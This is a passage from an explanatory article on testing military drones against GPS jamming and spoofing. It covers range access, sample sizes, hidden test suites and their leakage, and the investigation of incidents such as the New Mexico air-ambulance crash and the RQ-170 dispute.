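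Only two American sites, White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and the Nevada Test and Training Range, regularly host GPS and cellular jamming, according to a Joint Staff manual cited in Defense One's *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* (2025). Elsewhere, the FAA must approve the jamming and then publish a notice of how long the interruption will last. Defense One counted only 10 such notices in 2025 as of early December. Testers must also use a restricted Air Force model to calculate how far and for how long a test will disrupt the signal.

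Civil aviation has good reasons to want these limits. The military uses the code phrase "stop buzzer" to order an immediate halt to GPS jamming for safety reasons, as the RNT Foundation's *DoD Exercises Increasingly Jamming GPS, Interfering w/ Air Traffic* (2018) explains. A fatal aircraft crash near a military test range in November 2026 added to concern about expanding these tests, according to Vincent (2026), in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*. The crash's location isn't evidence that jamming caused it, but the crash may make regulators slower to approve new sites.

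The limits are particularly hard on small companies. White Sands is in heavy demand from the military's most complex programs, and many other ranges have no equipment for electronic warfare tests. Most of the companies in the Alaska trial had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before. The organiser, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial firms, had first considered Ukraine, where drones face real jamming every day, but getting approval was not feasible. Some well-funded American firms test in Ukraine on their own, but smaller ones can rarely afford to.

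In summer 2025 DIU set up a team called the Range Strike Group. Its first tasks were to identify the policies that slow electronic warfare tests, look for new locations and recommend where officials could simplify the rules. Will Ryan, one of its leaders, told Defense News that the aim wasn't to throw the rules away. He asked whether a remote site in Alaska needs the same rules as a site near New York City.

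In August 2026 the Army opened four ranges in the United States and a site in Morocco to private companies, according to Smith (2026), in *ATEC Opens Army Test Ranges to Industry*. Companies no longer needed an existing government partnership to request access (TechRadar, *The US Army is letting private drone makers test weapons*). In October the Army added two "permissive" sites for drone and counter-drone tests (Harper, 2026, *Army designates 2 additional 'permissive' sites for commercial vendors*). The Air Force was also working with the Army to open its own ranges to approved firms, according to Seck (2026), in *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*.

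Testers who have access to a range may still not be allowed to jam GPS. Army special warfare instructors told Defense One that at a range in Alabama they could use other electronic measures against drones but could not turn on a GPS jammer.

Where transmitting isn't allowed, the army can feed false positions directly into the drone's software during a real flight. This is a form of live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real equipment with simulated equipment and forces. Soldiers would see how the drone responds to a false position without anyone outside the range losing GPS. However, the method bypasses the antenna and receiver, so the army would need cable and chamber tests to learn whether a real spoofing signal could get through them to the software.

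### How many flights

The planning manual asks for a sample size and, where appropriate, the confidence and statistical power behind it. The simplest calculation applies to a test that allows no failures. If a drone succeeds on a fraction R of flights, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least R with confidence C, the army needs enough flights for that chance to be no more than 1 − C:

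n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

For a success rate of 90 percent and 80 percent confidence, this gives ln(0.2) / ln(0.9) = 15.3, so the army needs 16 flights. At 95 percent confidence it gives 28.4, so the army needs 29.

| Success rate to show | Flights at 80% confidence | Flights at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 14 |
| 90% | 16 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 |

Here, 95 percent confidence means that a drone with a true success rate of 90 percent or less would succeed on all 29 flights at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that this drone has a 95 percent probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the army knew beforehand.

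The 32 flights in the invented plan exceed the 29 needed. Each setting appears in 16 of them, so if no flight failed, the army could also claim a 90 percent success rate at 80 percent confidence for either turning flights or flights near buildings alone. It would have only eight turning flights near buildings, so its confidence in that rate for them would fall to 57 percent.

The hypothetical drone test described earlier was much more lenient. It required 36 successes in 40 flights. A drone that succeeds only 85 percent of the time would pass about one time in four, so passing would not prove a 90 percent success rate.

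A test that allows no failures often rejects good drones. A drone that succeeds on 95 percent of flights, well above the requirement, has only a 23 percent chance of completing 29 flights without a failure. The army can keep the same 95 percent confidence while allowing one failure in 46 flights or two in 61, which raises that drone's chance of passing to 32 or 41 percent. The manual calls this chance the test's power. The army has to choose the rule before the first flight, because adding flights after a failure until the results look acceptable would make the stated confidence false.

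The formula also assumes that the flights are independent. If one drone makes all 32 flights on one calm afternoon with one crew, the army learns a lot about that drone and that afternoon but much less about the other 499. Spreading the flights over several drones, crews and days costs more but makes the calculation more believable.

### Why a pass doesn't cover other kinds of spoofing

Suppose the invented drone succeeds on all 32 flights. On each flight the false position jumps two kilometres, as version 1 assumes, and the drone's navigation filter rejects the jump. A false position that drifts slowly could pass the same filter every time. R in the formula is the success rate under the conditions the army tests, and none of the flights includes a drift, so the drone could succeed on all 32 and still fail every time against a drift.

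More flights wouldn't help, just as they wouldn't have helped in the drone's first test at 15 kilometres. The simulation manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. Testing against the wrong kind of spoofing has an effect similar to that of a systematic error.

Testers who know how the drone works can sometimes extend a result to conditions they haven't tested. If the drone resists a jump from one direction and its antenna is symmetrical, it will probably resist the same jump from the opposite direction. But the reasoning has to fit the particular drone. For example, a drone that relies on an alarm for sudden rises in signal power may resist a strong false signal and still accept a weak one.

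### Letting the opposing team improvise

Adversarial testing lets a team search for attacks that the planned flights leave out. The 2025 guidebook describes it as using simulated adversary forces and AI to probe a system for weaknesses, work out how each weakness would affect the mission, and repeat the process as testers learn more. For the invented drone, the army could follow the 32 planned flights with ten in which an opposing team is free to change the power, timing and movement of the false signal. The team might also jam the receiver before spoofing it. The planning manual likewise calls for assessing threats in combination.

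The army shouldn't add these ten flights to the 32. The opposing team looks for conditions in which the drone fails, so six failures in ten wouldn't mean that the drone fails 60 percent of the time in use. The formula wouldn't apply to ten successes either, since the team might only have lacked skill or time. A failure is more informative because it shows that a particular attack works.

For AI components, the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 lists five kinds of attack that tests of survivability and lethality must include. The examples in the right-hand column are invented:

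| Attack | Meaning | A test on the invented drone |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data used to train, validate or test a model | Mislabel some training pictures of trucks in a copy of the data and see whether the developer's checks find them |
| Evasion | Deceiving the model so that it gives wrong results | Park trucks under patterned netting and fly over them |
| Interrogation | Querying the system to obtain information | Show a "captured" drone thousands of pictures and record what it recognises |
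| Extraction | Retrieving specific information or features from data | Use those answers to try to build a copy of the recognition model |
| Counter-AI techniques | The manual gives no definition | Agree on a list with the intelligence staff beforehand |

The manual defines extraction as something closer to ordinary data analysis than to an attack. Security researchers usually use the word to mean stealing a model or its training data, and the invented test follows that meaning. Because two of the five terms are unclear, different test teams could meet the requirement with very different tests.

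The list appears in the manual's rules for live-fire testing, while the general rules for testing AI models say only that the work "may include" checking performance under adversarial attack. The list also doesn't cover satellite spoofing directly, so a team that worked only from it could test the drone's vehicle recognition thoroughly without ever transmitting a false position.

An opponent could combine several of the attacks. If it captured one drone, its engineers could query the recognition model, build a copy and use the copy to design netting that hides trucks. Testing the netting alone would show only whether one pattern works, so the army could also give a team a drone and a month to see how quickly an opponent could find a better one. Version 1 assumes that the opponent has no captured drone, so the army would need a separate threat assumption for this test.

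According to the guidebook, adversarial testing relies on assumptions about the adversary's behaviour that may not match real threats, requires people and equipment, and wears out the systems under test through repeated attacks, so the army may have to buy extra ones. An opposing team that has always used jammers will tend to look for weaknesses to jamming, and even a skilled team can only use the transmitters it has. If the team's only transmitter can't produce a gradual drift, all ten improvised flights will miss the same weakness as the 32 planned ones.

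## Keeping the test suite current and out of the developer's hands

The army maintains a test suite of flights, recorded signals, vehicle pictures and pass marks to judge the hypothetical drone and its later versions. The suite becomes less useful over time because opponents change their equipment and developers learn what the tests contain. A drone can then keep passing without being better prepared for a new attack.

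### Four kinds of data

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 divides data for AI models into four sets and hides one from the developer. The picture counts below are invented.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | The invented drone's vehicle recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developer and testers | 8,000 labelled pictures |
| Validation | Adjust the model's settings during development | Developer and testers | 1,000 pictures from the same flights |
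| Test | Check the finished model, with both sides using the same data | Developer and testers | 1,000 pictures, also from those flights |
| Independent test | Judge how the model performs on data its developer has never seen | Testers and the trusted agent who helps them | 400 pictures from the army's own flights |

The independent set can't share any item with the other three sets. It has to represent real operations, allow for false or faulty inputs, and include both familiar and new kinds of examples. The manual's categories were written for AI models. The drone's navigation filter isn't an AI model, but the army can withhold recorded spoofing signals from the developer in the same way.

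A ban on items shared between the training and test sets still allows near-duplicates. Suppose the developer's 10,000 pictures are video frames from 50 flights, with 200 frames from each. If the developer picks 1,000 test pictures at random, about 20 frames from each flight end up in the test set, and most of them nearly match a frame in the training set. The model can then score well by memorizing those scenes. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing and may give outside testers a share of it. An independent set made that way would have the same weakness, so the army is better off collecting its own pictures, or at least reserving whole flights for testing.

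The manual also says that testing "may include" making the independent set more comprehensive over time, but it requires the test plan to describe how testers will develop and maintain the set. Extra pictures help most with rare conditions. If the set has only 20 pictures of vehicles in snow and the model recognises 16, its true success rate in snow could plausibly be between 58 and 92 percent.

### The trusted agent

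Under the manual, the program manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test datasets. The operational test agency works with the agent to choose and reserve data that the developer hasn't used for training. The manual's glossary doesn't define "trusted agent", so each program must decide whether the agent is an official, a government laboratory or a contractor. Since the program manager benefits if the system passes, the army should choose someone who works for neither the program office nor the developer.

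The manual's wording could also cause a dispute if used in a contract. It tells testers in one paragraph to withhold "the test datasets" and in another to share the ordinary test set with the developer. A contract that explicitly named the independent set as the one to withhold would avoid this problem.

Someone also has to decide whether the hidden data are good enough for the purpose. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense expects testers to insist on making that decision themselves for independent data, and recommends that they help divide the data. When it published the guidebook, the department had issued no official guidance on how to meet its own rules for accrediting such datasets.

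### What to tell developers

A developer who knows the test conditions can prepare for them, reproduce a failure and challenge an unfair result. If the surrogate transmitted at ten times the agreed power, for example, the developer would need the agreed figure and a recording of the signal to prove it. But knowing every detail also lets the developer build a drone that copes with those conditions and few others.

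The organisers of Jammertest, Norway's annual open-air trial of satellite navigation equipment, publish almost everything about it. *Jammertest* (2026), written by staff of the Norwegian authorities that run the trial, explains that the organisers post the test catalogue and transmission plan publicly and release logs of what they actually transmitted. Participants can propose new tests and can return another year to check a repair against the same interference. This openness suits an event where companies come to find their own faults and the organisers don't collect information about them. But the organisers also want surviving Jammertest to become a selling point, which would give companies a reason to prepare specifically for the tests in the catalogue.

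NIST keeps the data for its face recognition tests secret. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* says the tests help government agencies decide where to use the technology. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that NIST gives developers no training images, but names the types of image in the tests, such as visa photos and police mugshots, and points to public collections with similar pictures. Developers therefore know roughly what to expect without having seen the test images.

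The army could use a similar compromise for the invented drone. If it added a slowly drifting false position to the suite, it could tell every bidder the success rule, the kinds of interference and the range of each condition, including drifts of 0.5 to 4 metres per second. It would withhold the exact drift speed, when the transmitter starts and where the vehicles are parked. Bidders could design for the whole range and would have little ground to complain about any value inside it. The army should give them this information in confidence, because the opponent could use a public list to work out which attacks the drone had never faced.

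Developers should be able to appeal a result even though the test is secret. The trusted agent could examine the recording of a disputed flight without giving it to the developer. Before the test, the army could also send the developer a digital fingerprint of the sealed test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The agent could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the test after seeing the results.

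### How results give a secret test away

A secret test can leak without anyone copying it, because every result tells the developer something. Take the simplified navigation filter described earlier, which accepts a steady drift as long as five times the drift's speed stays below the filter's limit. Suppose the hidden test uses a drift of 2 metres per second and the army reports only a pass or a fail:

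| Submission | Filter's limit | Result | What the developer learns about the hidden drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 m | Fail | No faster than 3 m/s |
| Second | 12 m | Fail | No faster than 2.4 m/s |
| Third | 9 m | Pass | Between 1.8 and 2.4 m/s |

After three results, the developer knows the secret drift speed fairly closely and has a drone that passes. The same drone would still accept a drift of 1.5 metres per second, which would put it 894 metres off after ten minutes. The developer may have done nothing dishonest, since engineers normally adjust a design until it passes. Changing the drift speed before each retest would make the developer's search for that speed much less useful.

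Luck adds to the problem when a developer can submit many versions. Suppose the vehicle recogniser must identify 332 of the 400 hidden pictures (83 percent) to pass, and every version has a true success rate of 80 percent. A single version would pass by luck about 7 percent of the time. If the developer submitted 20 versions whose errors were unrelated, at least one would pass about 78 percent of the time. Versions of one model usually share many errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the army would still be mistaking the luckiest version for the best.

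NIST usually lets a developer submit only one face recognition algorithm every four months, partly to save computing time and partly to slow down tuning to the test data, according to Grother and colleagues. At that pace, 20 submissions would take more than six years. NIST kept this interval for its main face recognition tests after it renamed the program.

Four months would be a long time for a drone developer who can repair a fault in a week. The army could allow unlimited runs on the shared test set, a few on the independent set, and a single run on a sealed part of the independent set just before the purchase. It could also report results by broad category, such as "failed against drift", without giving the exact error on each flight. The developer would then have less information for repairing the fault, so the army might release the full data for a failed test and replace that test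 with a new one.

The tested product can also reveal the test to its developer. NIST runs developers' software on its own computers and forbids the software to contact any outside server. If NIST catches a violation, it stops all tests for that organisation and deletes the organisation's reports. A drone is harder to control because its flight recorder may store the whole false signal, and the developer normally gets the drone back. The army can hold the recorder's data until it has replaced the test, or accept that the developer now knows the test.

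### A maintenance routine

Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to track versions of the data and the models, and to relate changes in performance to earlier tests. It leaves much of the record-keeping to each program. The invented army could keep a register with an entry like this for every test:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number | S-12, which replaces S-07 |
| Content | False position drifts at 2 m/s for ten minutes |
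| Threat assumption | Spoofing, skill field: gradual drift is plausible but unobserved |
| Equipment | Signal simulator connected by cable, software release 4.1 |
| Disclosure | Bidders know the range of speeds but not the exact speed |
| Review | Last on 1 March; next on 1 June |
| Use | Three drone software releases, all from one developer |
| Access | Two testers and the trusted agent, with dates and reasons |
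| Retirement | When the developer obtains the recording or analysts withdraw the assumption |

The link to the threat assumption saves the most work, because when analysts revise their view of the opponent's skill, testers can search the register for every test that depends on the old view. At each review, they can also look for assumptions that no test covers and tests that nobody can justify any longer. A review every three months, plus an extra one after an incident, would suit an opponent that changes its electronic methods quickly.

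A changed test needs a new number. If the army changed the drift speed in test S-07 but kept the number, somebody comparing two reports a year later would think the drone had faced the same test twice. In Jammertest (2023), the signal description for that year's event, organisers strike out a changed test and give its replacement a new number. The suite also needs a version number, and every result should name both that version and the drone's software release.

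Testers should retire a test from the hidden suite once the developer knows its contents, and they can move it to the shared set. It is harder to decide what to do with a test that every drone passes. In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, Jammertest's head says the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point in the campaign. That is a useful aim for a test suite, because a test that every drone passes can't separate a good drone from a better one. Such a test can still show that a software update has broken an old protection, so the army could automate it and stop using range time for it. The army should archive each retired test with the reason it was retired, since opponents sometimes go back to old methods.

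An access log shows who opened a file and when, but not what a tester told a former colleague at the manufacturer. The log should therefore also count the results each developer has received, so that the army can replace a test after a set number of runs even if nobody suspects a leak.

### Comparing scores when the suite changes

Replacing tests makes scores from different years hard to compare. The usual remedy is to keep a core of tests unchanged. Suppose the invented drone's suite has 400 recorded scenarios that testers feed into the receiver by cable. Half are the core, and the army replaces the other half between suite 1.0 and suite 2.0.

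| Drone software and suite | Core passed (of 200) | Changing half passed (of 200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 on suite 1.0 | 150 | 170 | 320 (80%) |
| Release 2 on suite 2.0 | 180 | 120 | 300 (75%) |
| Release 1 on suite 2.0 | 150 | 90 | 240 (60%) |

The new software is better than the old, even though its total is lower in the first two rows. Its core score rose from 75 to 90 percent. The army can confirm the improvement by running the old software on the new suite, as in the last row. Release 1 passes only 45 percent of the new scenarios, while release 2 passes 60 percent. Both releases score lower on these scenarios than on the core, so the new half of the suite is harder.

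The last row also helps show whether the developer has tuned the system to the core. Testers use the core every time, so it leaks faster than the rest, and a developer could use what leaks to raise the core score. Release 2 gains 15 percentage points on the core and 15 on scenarios new to both releases, so there is no sign of tuning. If release 1 had also passed 120 of the new scenarios, the whole gain would have come from familiar tests, and the army would have reason to doubt it.

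Running old software on new tests takes time, and NIST does it only to a limited extent. Grother and colleagues write that NIST runs each developer's two latest algorithms through all active tests but may never run older ones on new datasets. They acknowledge that the main results could therefore omit an older algorithm that is better than its successors. The army could limit its own work by keeping just one old release for comparison.

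A core set of tests also becomes outdated as the opponent changes. The army can keep using it to measure progress while basing the pass mark on tests of current threats. Otherwise, a drone could fail against a new spoofer and still pass overall by doing well in easy tests against one the opponent no longer uses. Cable tests suit the core set better than flights because testers can't repeat a flight exactly.

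### Shared government tools

Much of this work is the same for every program, but American defense programs have tended to build their own tools. In *CDAO JATIC*, the contractor Kitware describes the Defense Department's test tools as fragmented, with few guarantees that one program's software will work with another's. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to supply shared tools. According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), these include software for splitting datasets and checking labels, and a test platform that programs can install themselves.

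CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and is now under the department's chief technology officer. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline its work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office move faster. JATIC survived the reorganisation. In July 2026 CDAO's website still offered it for testing models and making tests reproducible and traceable, but that doesn't show how often anyone updates the software. A program office considering JATIC should ask for a list of recent releases and the name of whoever fixes faults.

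There is better evidence that NIST maintains its face recognition tests. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported a new edition of the results in March 2026, following one in January, with algorithms from two new developers and about six returning ones. The program has run continuously for years under the same basic rules, so it's a reasonable model for a shared hidden test, although it tests software on stored images rather than aircraft in flight.

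NIST has since started a broader program on the same principle, the AI Technology Evaluation, which launched on 24 July with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). Organisations with data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models, which NIST runs on data the developers can't see. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, and it logs changes to its published plan. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and a model's results may not carry over to new data or tasks.

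A drone buyer can't yet get much from NIST's system. None of the first tests involves false satellite signals, and participation is voluntary. NIST designed the system to protect sensitive but unclassified data, so classified recordings of an opponent's spoofer would have to be stored elsewhere. Another NIST body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov. The center also partnered on AI evaluation with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. Confidential testing might eventually let a developer and an army run a secret model on secret data without giving each other the model or the data.

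Sharing software is less risky than sharing hidden data. If ten drone programs used the same secret spoofing recordings and one developer obtained them, all ten would need new tests. The army could use shared tools for splitting data, scoring and record-keeping, and still make its own recordings.

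## Finding out what happened after an incident

An incident in the field can reveal an attack that the test suite leaves out, but only if investigators can work out what happened. Suppose the invented drone reports three vehicles 1.2 kilometres from where soldiers later find them, and then doesn't return. The army needs to know what failed, who caused the failure, and what that person must have been able to do. Each of these findings needs its own evidence. A navigation log may show what failed without helping much to identify who caused it or what they could do.

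Some of the people who know the drone best have a stake in what the investigation finds. The developer might have to repair a faulty design on 500 drones, so it would rather blame the opponent. The analysts who assumed that the opponent couldn't produce a gradual drift would rather blame a fault. Investigators from outside both groups should therefore hold the original records and give everyone else copies.

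### Preserving the records

Investigators should start with the records that disappear first. A radio monitoring station may overwrite its recordings within days, and other drones in the area may erase their logs on their next flight. The ground station's log, the pictures the drone transmitted and the exact software release usually last longer. If soldiers recover the drone, they should leave it switched off until a technician has copied its memory, because turning it on can overwrite the end of the flight log.

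Two drones crashed in south-eastern Finland on 29 March 2026, and police found that one of them, a Ukrainian drone, had carried an unexploded warhead, according to Inayatullah (2026), in *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead*. The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported that authorities blew up the drone near Kouvola late that evening. A controlled explosion protects the people nearby, which sometimes has to come first, but it can destroy the memory chips investigators want. Photographs and radio measurements taken beforehand from a safe distance preserve at least some evidence.

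### Rebuilding the timeline

Next, investigators put every record on one clock. This is harder when they suspect spoofing, because many machines get both their time and their position from satellite signals, and a false signal can shift both. For the invented drone, the army could line up the logs using commands that appear in both the ground station's record and the drone's telemetry, the data it sent back during the flight.

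A good timeline can establish a lot about an incident. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso in New Mexico hit a mountain during military GPS jamming, killing all four people aboard. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, combines radio calls with records of the flight from a commercial flight tracker aboard and from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their positions, as determined by satellite navigation.

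| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:58:39 | Recorded ADS-B positions drop from one every 2–3 seconds to about one a minute |
| 00:00:26 | The controller says the aircraft is 1,000 feet too high; the pilot reports losing GPS |
| 00:01:17 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:07:34 | ADS-B positions return to one every 2–3 seconds |
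| 00:08:30 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume jamming |
| 00:10:27 | ADS-B positions drop to about one a minute again |
| 00:15:26 | The tracker records its last position, about 250 feet from the point of impact |

The ADS-B record improved after the request to stop jamming and deteriorated again after the military was allowed to resume. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. A fault in one aircraft's equipment would explain this poorly. However, the flight tracker recorded GPS positions throughout, so receivers on the same aircraft evidently responded differently. Its data can't show what the pilots saw on their displays.

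Knowing that jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS doesn't explain why the plane crashed. The crew had accepted a visual approach on a moonless night, with mountains of up to 10,201 feet between them and the airport. The military had also warned pilots about the jamming in advance. Funk (2026) reports in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that experts said the crew should have been able to land using ground beacons or by sight, and that investigators would name a cause only in their final report in 2027.

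The NTSB's preliminary report names no cause, but other accounts went beyond the evidence to different degrees. The US Department of the Interior's safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), said the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. The headline of Combs's *US military GPS jamming caused plane crash in New Mexico, report says* (2026) makes a stronger claim.

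### What each explanation predicts

Before examining the signal data in detail, investigators should write down the rival explanations and what each would leave in the records. Otherwise they may read whatever they find as support for their first guess. For the invented drone, the list might look like this:

| Explanation | Satellite receiver | Inertial sensors | Radio and command records |
|---|---|---|---|
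| Faulty satellite receiver | Wrong or missing positions on this drone only | Disagree with the receiver | Other receivers nearby work normally |
| Faulty inertial sensor | Correct positions | Drift away from the receiver; the drift may recur on a workbench | Nothing unusual |
| Operator error | Correct positions | Agree with the receiver | The ground station sent a wrong route or setting |
| Jamming | Noise rises and satellites drop out | Continue alone, with a growing error | Other receivers lose GPS too |
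| Spoofing | Healthy or unusually strong signals; plausible but false positions | Disagree with the receiver | A monitor may pick up an extra signal; other receivers may show similar false positions |
| Intrusion into the control link | Correct positions | Agree with the receiver | The drone received commands that the ground station never sent |

When the satellite receiver and the inertial sensors disagree, the army can't tell from that alone which is wrong. Spoofing that slowly shifts the reported position leaves a small, steady mismatch, and a faulty accelerometer could leave a similar one. To tell the two causes apart, the army needs a third measurement, such as pictures it can match to landmarks on the ground.

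After the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, an outside company, Pole Star Global, compared the ship's broadcast positions with a satellite image. gCaptain reported that the company attributed a group of positions farther south to probable interference. The image is good evidence that those positions were wrong, but weaker evidence that they caused the grounding, because the crew could also have used radar or looked outside. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* noted that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed spoofing.

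Several explanations can be true of the same incident. An Azerbaijan Airlines jet that crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024 had lost GPS on its way to Grozny. According to the state news agency AZERTAC, the preliminary report found that the aircraft had been airworthy at departure and that both engines worked until the accident. Those findings left GPS interference as a possible cause. Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny* described later findings that fragments of an iron-based alloy from outside the aircraft had made holes in a hydraulic pipe, damage that the GPS loss could not explain.

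Ordinary malfunctions also belong on the list of possible causes, even where an attack seems more likely. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes an Australian case with no attacker. A traffic operator dismissed an unusual grounding alert as erroneous, so the ship's crew wasn't warned in time that they were near a reef. Investigators who stopped at the malfunction would have missed the operator's mistake.

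### When the machine is lost or captured

The most useful records are usually stored on the machine. If the hypothetical drone never returns, the army loses the receiver's raw signal measurements, the full inertial record and any pictures the drone hadn't yet sent. The army still has the telemetry, but the positions in it come from the navigation system under suspicion.

The army can prepare for this by having each drone send home a short summary every second of signal strengths, the number of satellites and the filter's mismatch. At 20 bytes a second, an hour of flight would take 72 kilobytes. The opponent could still jam the link, so these summaries don't replace the onboard recorder.

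The surviving logs are an unrepresentative sample because drones that meet the strongest interference are the least likely to return. An analyst who studies only recovered drones will therefore tend to underestimate the opponent. If the opponent recovers a lost drone, it also gets the flight recorder and can publish only the data that support its account.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone that Iran obtained in December 2011. An unnamed Iranian engineer claimed in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that Iran had hijacked it. In passages quoted in *More on the Captured U.S. Drone* (Schneier, 2011), the engineer said that Iran jammed the drone's communications link to force it onto autopilot, then used false satellite positions to make it land where the Iranians wanted. According to Fox News,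 the engineer said Iran had learned the technique from drones it had captured earlier. Fox News also quoted a senior US official who called the claim "ludicrous".

Some evidence supports the possibility that Iran spoofed the drone. Iran did have the drone, and The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) noted that Iran's account drew on vulnerabilities described in US Air Force documents. A WIRED article excerpted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *WIRED* (2011) said spoofing the drone would be "way harder" than Iran suggested but not implausible. American officials denied that the drone had been spoofed, yet the government never explained how it had gone so far off course, according to RNT Foundation's *Drone Shoot Down* (2019). University of Texas experiments on small helicopter drones later showed that false GPS signals can move an aircraft, although the experiments used civil equipment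 at short range.

There are also several objections, and they don't all count against the same part of the story:

- The RQ-170's procedure for a lost link didn't include landing by itself at its home base, according to The Aviationist. This undermines the claim that Iran tricked the drone into landing, but a false signal could still have pulled it off course.
- Iran apparently didn't know for some time that the drone had come down, according to people quoted in a forum post, *So, as it turns out, the Iranians didn't even know*. If they are right, Iran can't have guided it to the ground.
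- An analyst in the same post said that GPS wasn't the drone's primary navigation sensor. This is a weaker objection than it looks, because a secondary sensor can still corrupt a position estimate, as it did in the 2012 helicopter trial.
- Iran would have needed to know the drone's location to within metres, according to UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran’s RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim*. That is difficult with a stealth aircraft. The same article considered it plausible that the drone had met GPS jamming.

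The main witnesses on both sides are anonymous, and several have a stake in the answer. The guided landing looks unlikely, but a fault, jamming or a cruder form of spoofing remain possible. Two governments hold the records that could show which explanation is right, and neither has released them. After 2011, an analyst could reasonably have listed spoofing of military drones as a plausible threat, but not as something Iran had been observed to do.

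### Stray drones around the Baltic

In 2026, drones that Ukraine had launched at Russia strayed into several neighbouring countries. Finland carried out one of the more informative public inquiries, in which its police and Border Guard investigated four drones that fell there in March and April. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), they found that all four came from Ukraine, that nobody had aimed them at Finland, and that the weather and strong satellite interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland had contributed to their straying.

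The wind was blowing almost from the south, according to Kurs' *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs*. Wind and interference would have made each other's effects worse, because a drone that knows its position can correct for a side wind, but one that has lost its position and only holds a compass heading drifts. A side wind of 10 metres per second would move it 36 kilometres in an hour.

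The reported finding explains why the drones strayed, but it doesn't identify a transmitter or distinguish jamming from spoofing. The prosecutor then closed the case. Police pointed out that this did not mean the drones had entered Finnish airspace lawfully, according to Kaleva's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026). The closure of a criminal case therefore doesn't show whether investigators found a technical cause.

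Estonian prosecutors could not establish the origin of a drone that hit a power plant chimney at Auvere on 25 March. The explosion left too little evidence, even with an expert examination and advice from Ukraine, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). In December the defense minister nevertheless included the strike in his count of Ukrainian drones, as Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reported. Prosecutors need stronger evidence of a drone's origin than a minister needs to count incursions.

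The minister listed errors in setting routes, technical errors, electronic interference and Russian air defense fire as possible causes. Of the thousands of drones that had attacked targets near Estonia, 39 had crossed the border, a share small enough for ordinary mistakes to explain. But all 39 came on 12 days between March and November. Unrelated faults would probably have been more spread out, so the clustering suggests a shared cause, such as interference or a bad route plan. It could also reflect the days when Ukraine launched the most drones.

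A Ukrainian official was more definite, blaming Russian spoofing after a drone hit a Latvian fuel depot in May (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine probably knows its drones' routes better than anyone else, but it also has a strong reason to blame Russia for damage to a friendly country.

Lithuania also blamed Russian spoofing. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. That reach doesn't show that any particular drone was spoofed. By the horizon formula used earlier, a transmitter on a 30-metre mast could reach 450 kilometres only if the receiver were about 11,000 metres up, where airliners fly. A drone at 100 metres would be below the horizon beyond about 63 kilometres.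 Livingstone places the transmitters in Kaliningrad, more than 600 kilometres from Auvere, so if spoofing sent the Auvere drone off course, the signal probably came from somewhere else.

### Calculating the chance of spoofing

Investigators often must answer before they have all the records. If they use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, they at least have to show how they reached their answer. They estimate how likely each explanation was before they saw a piece of evidence, then multiply that by the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probability of each explanation.

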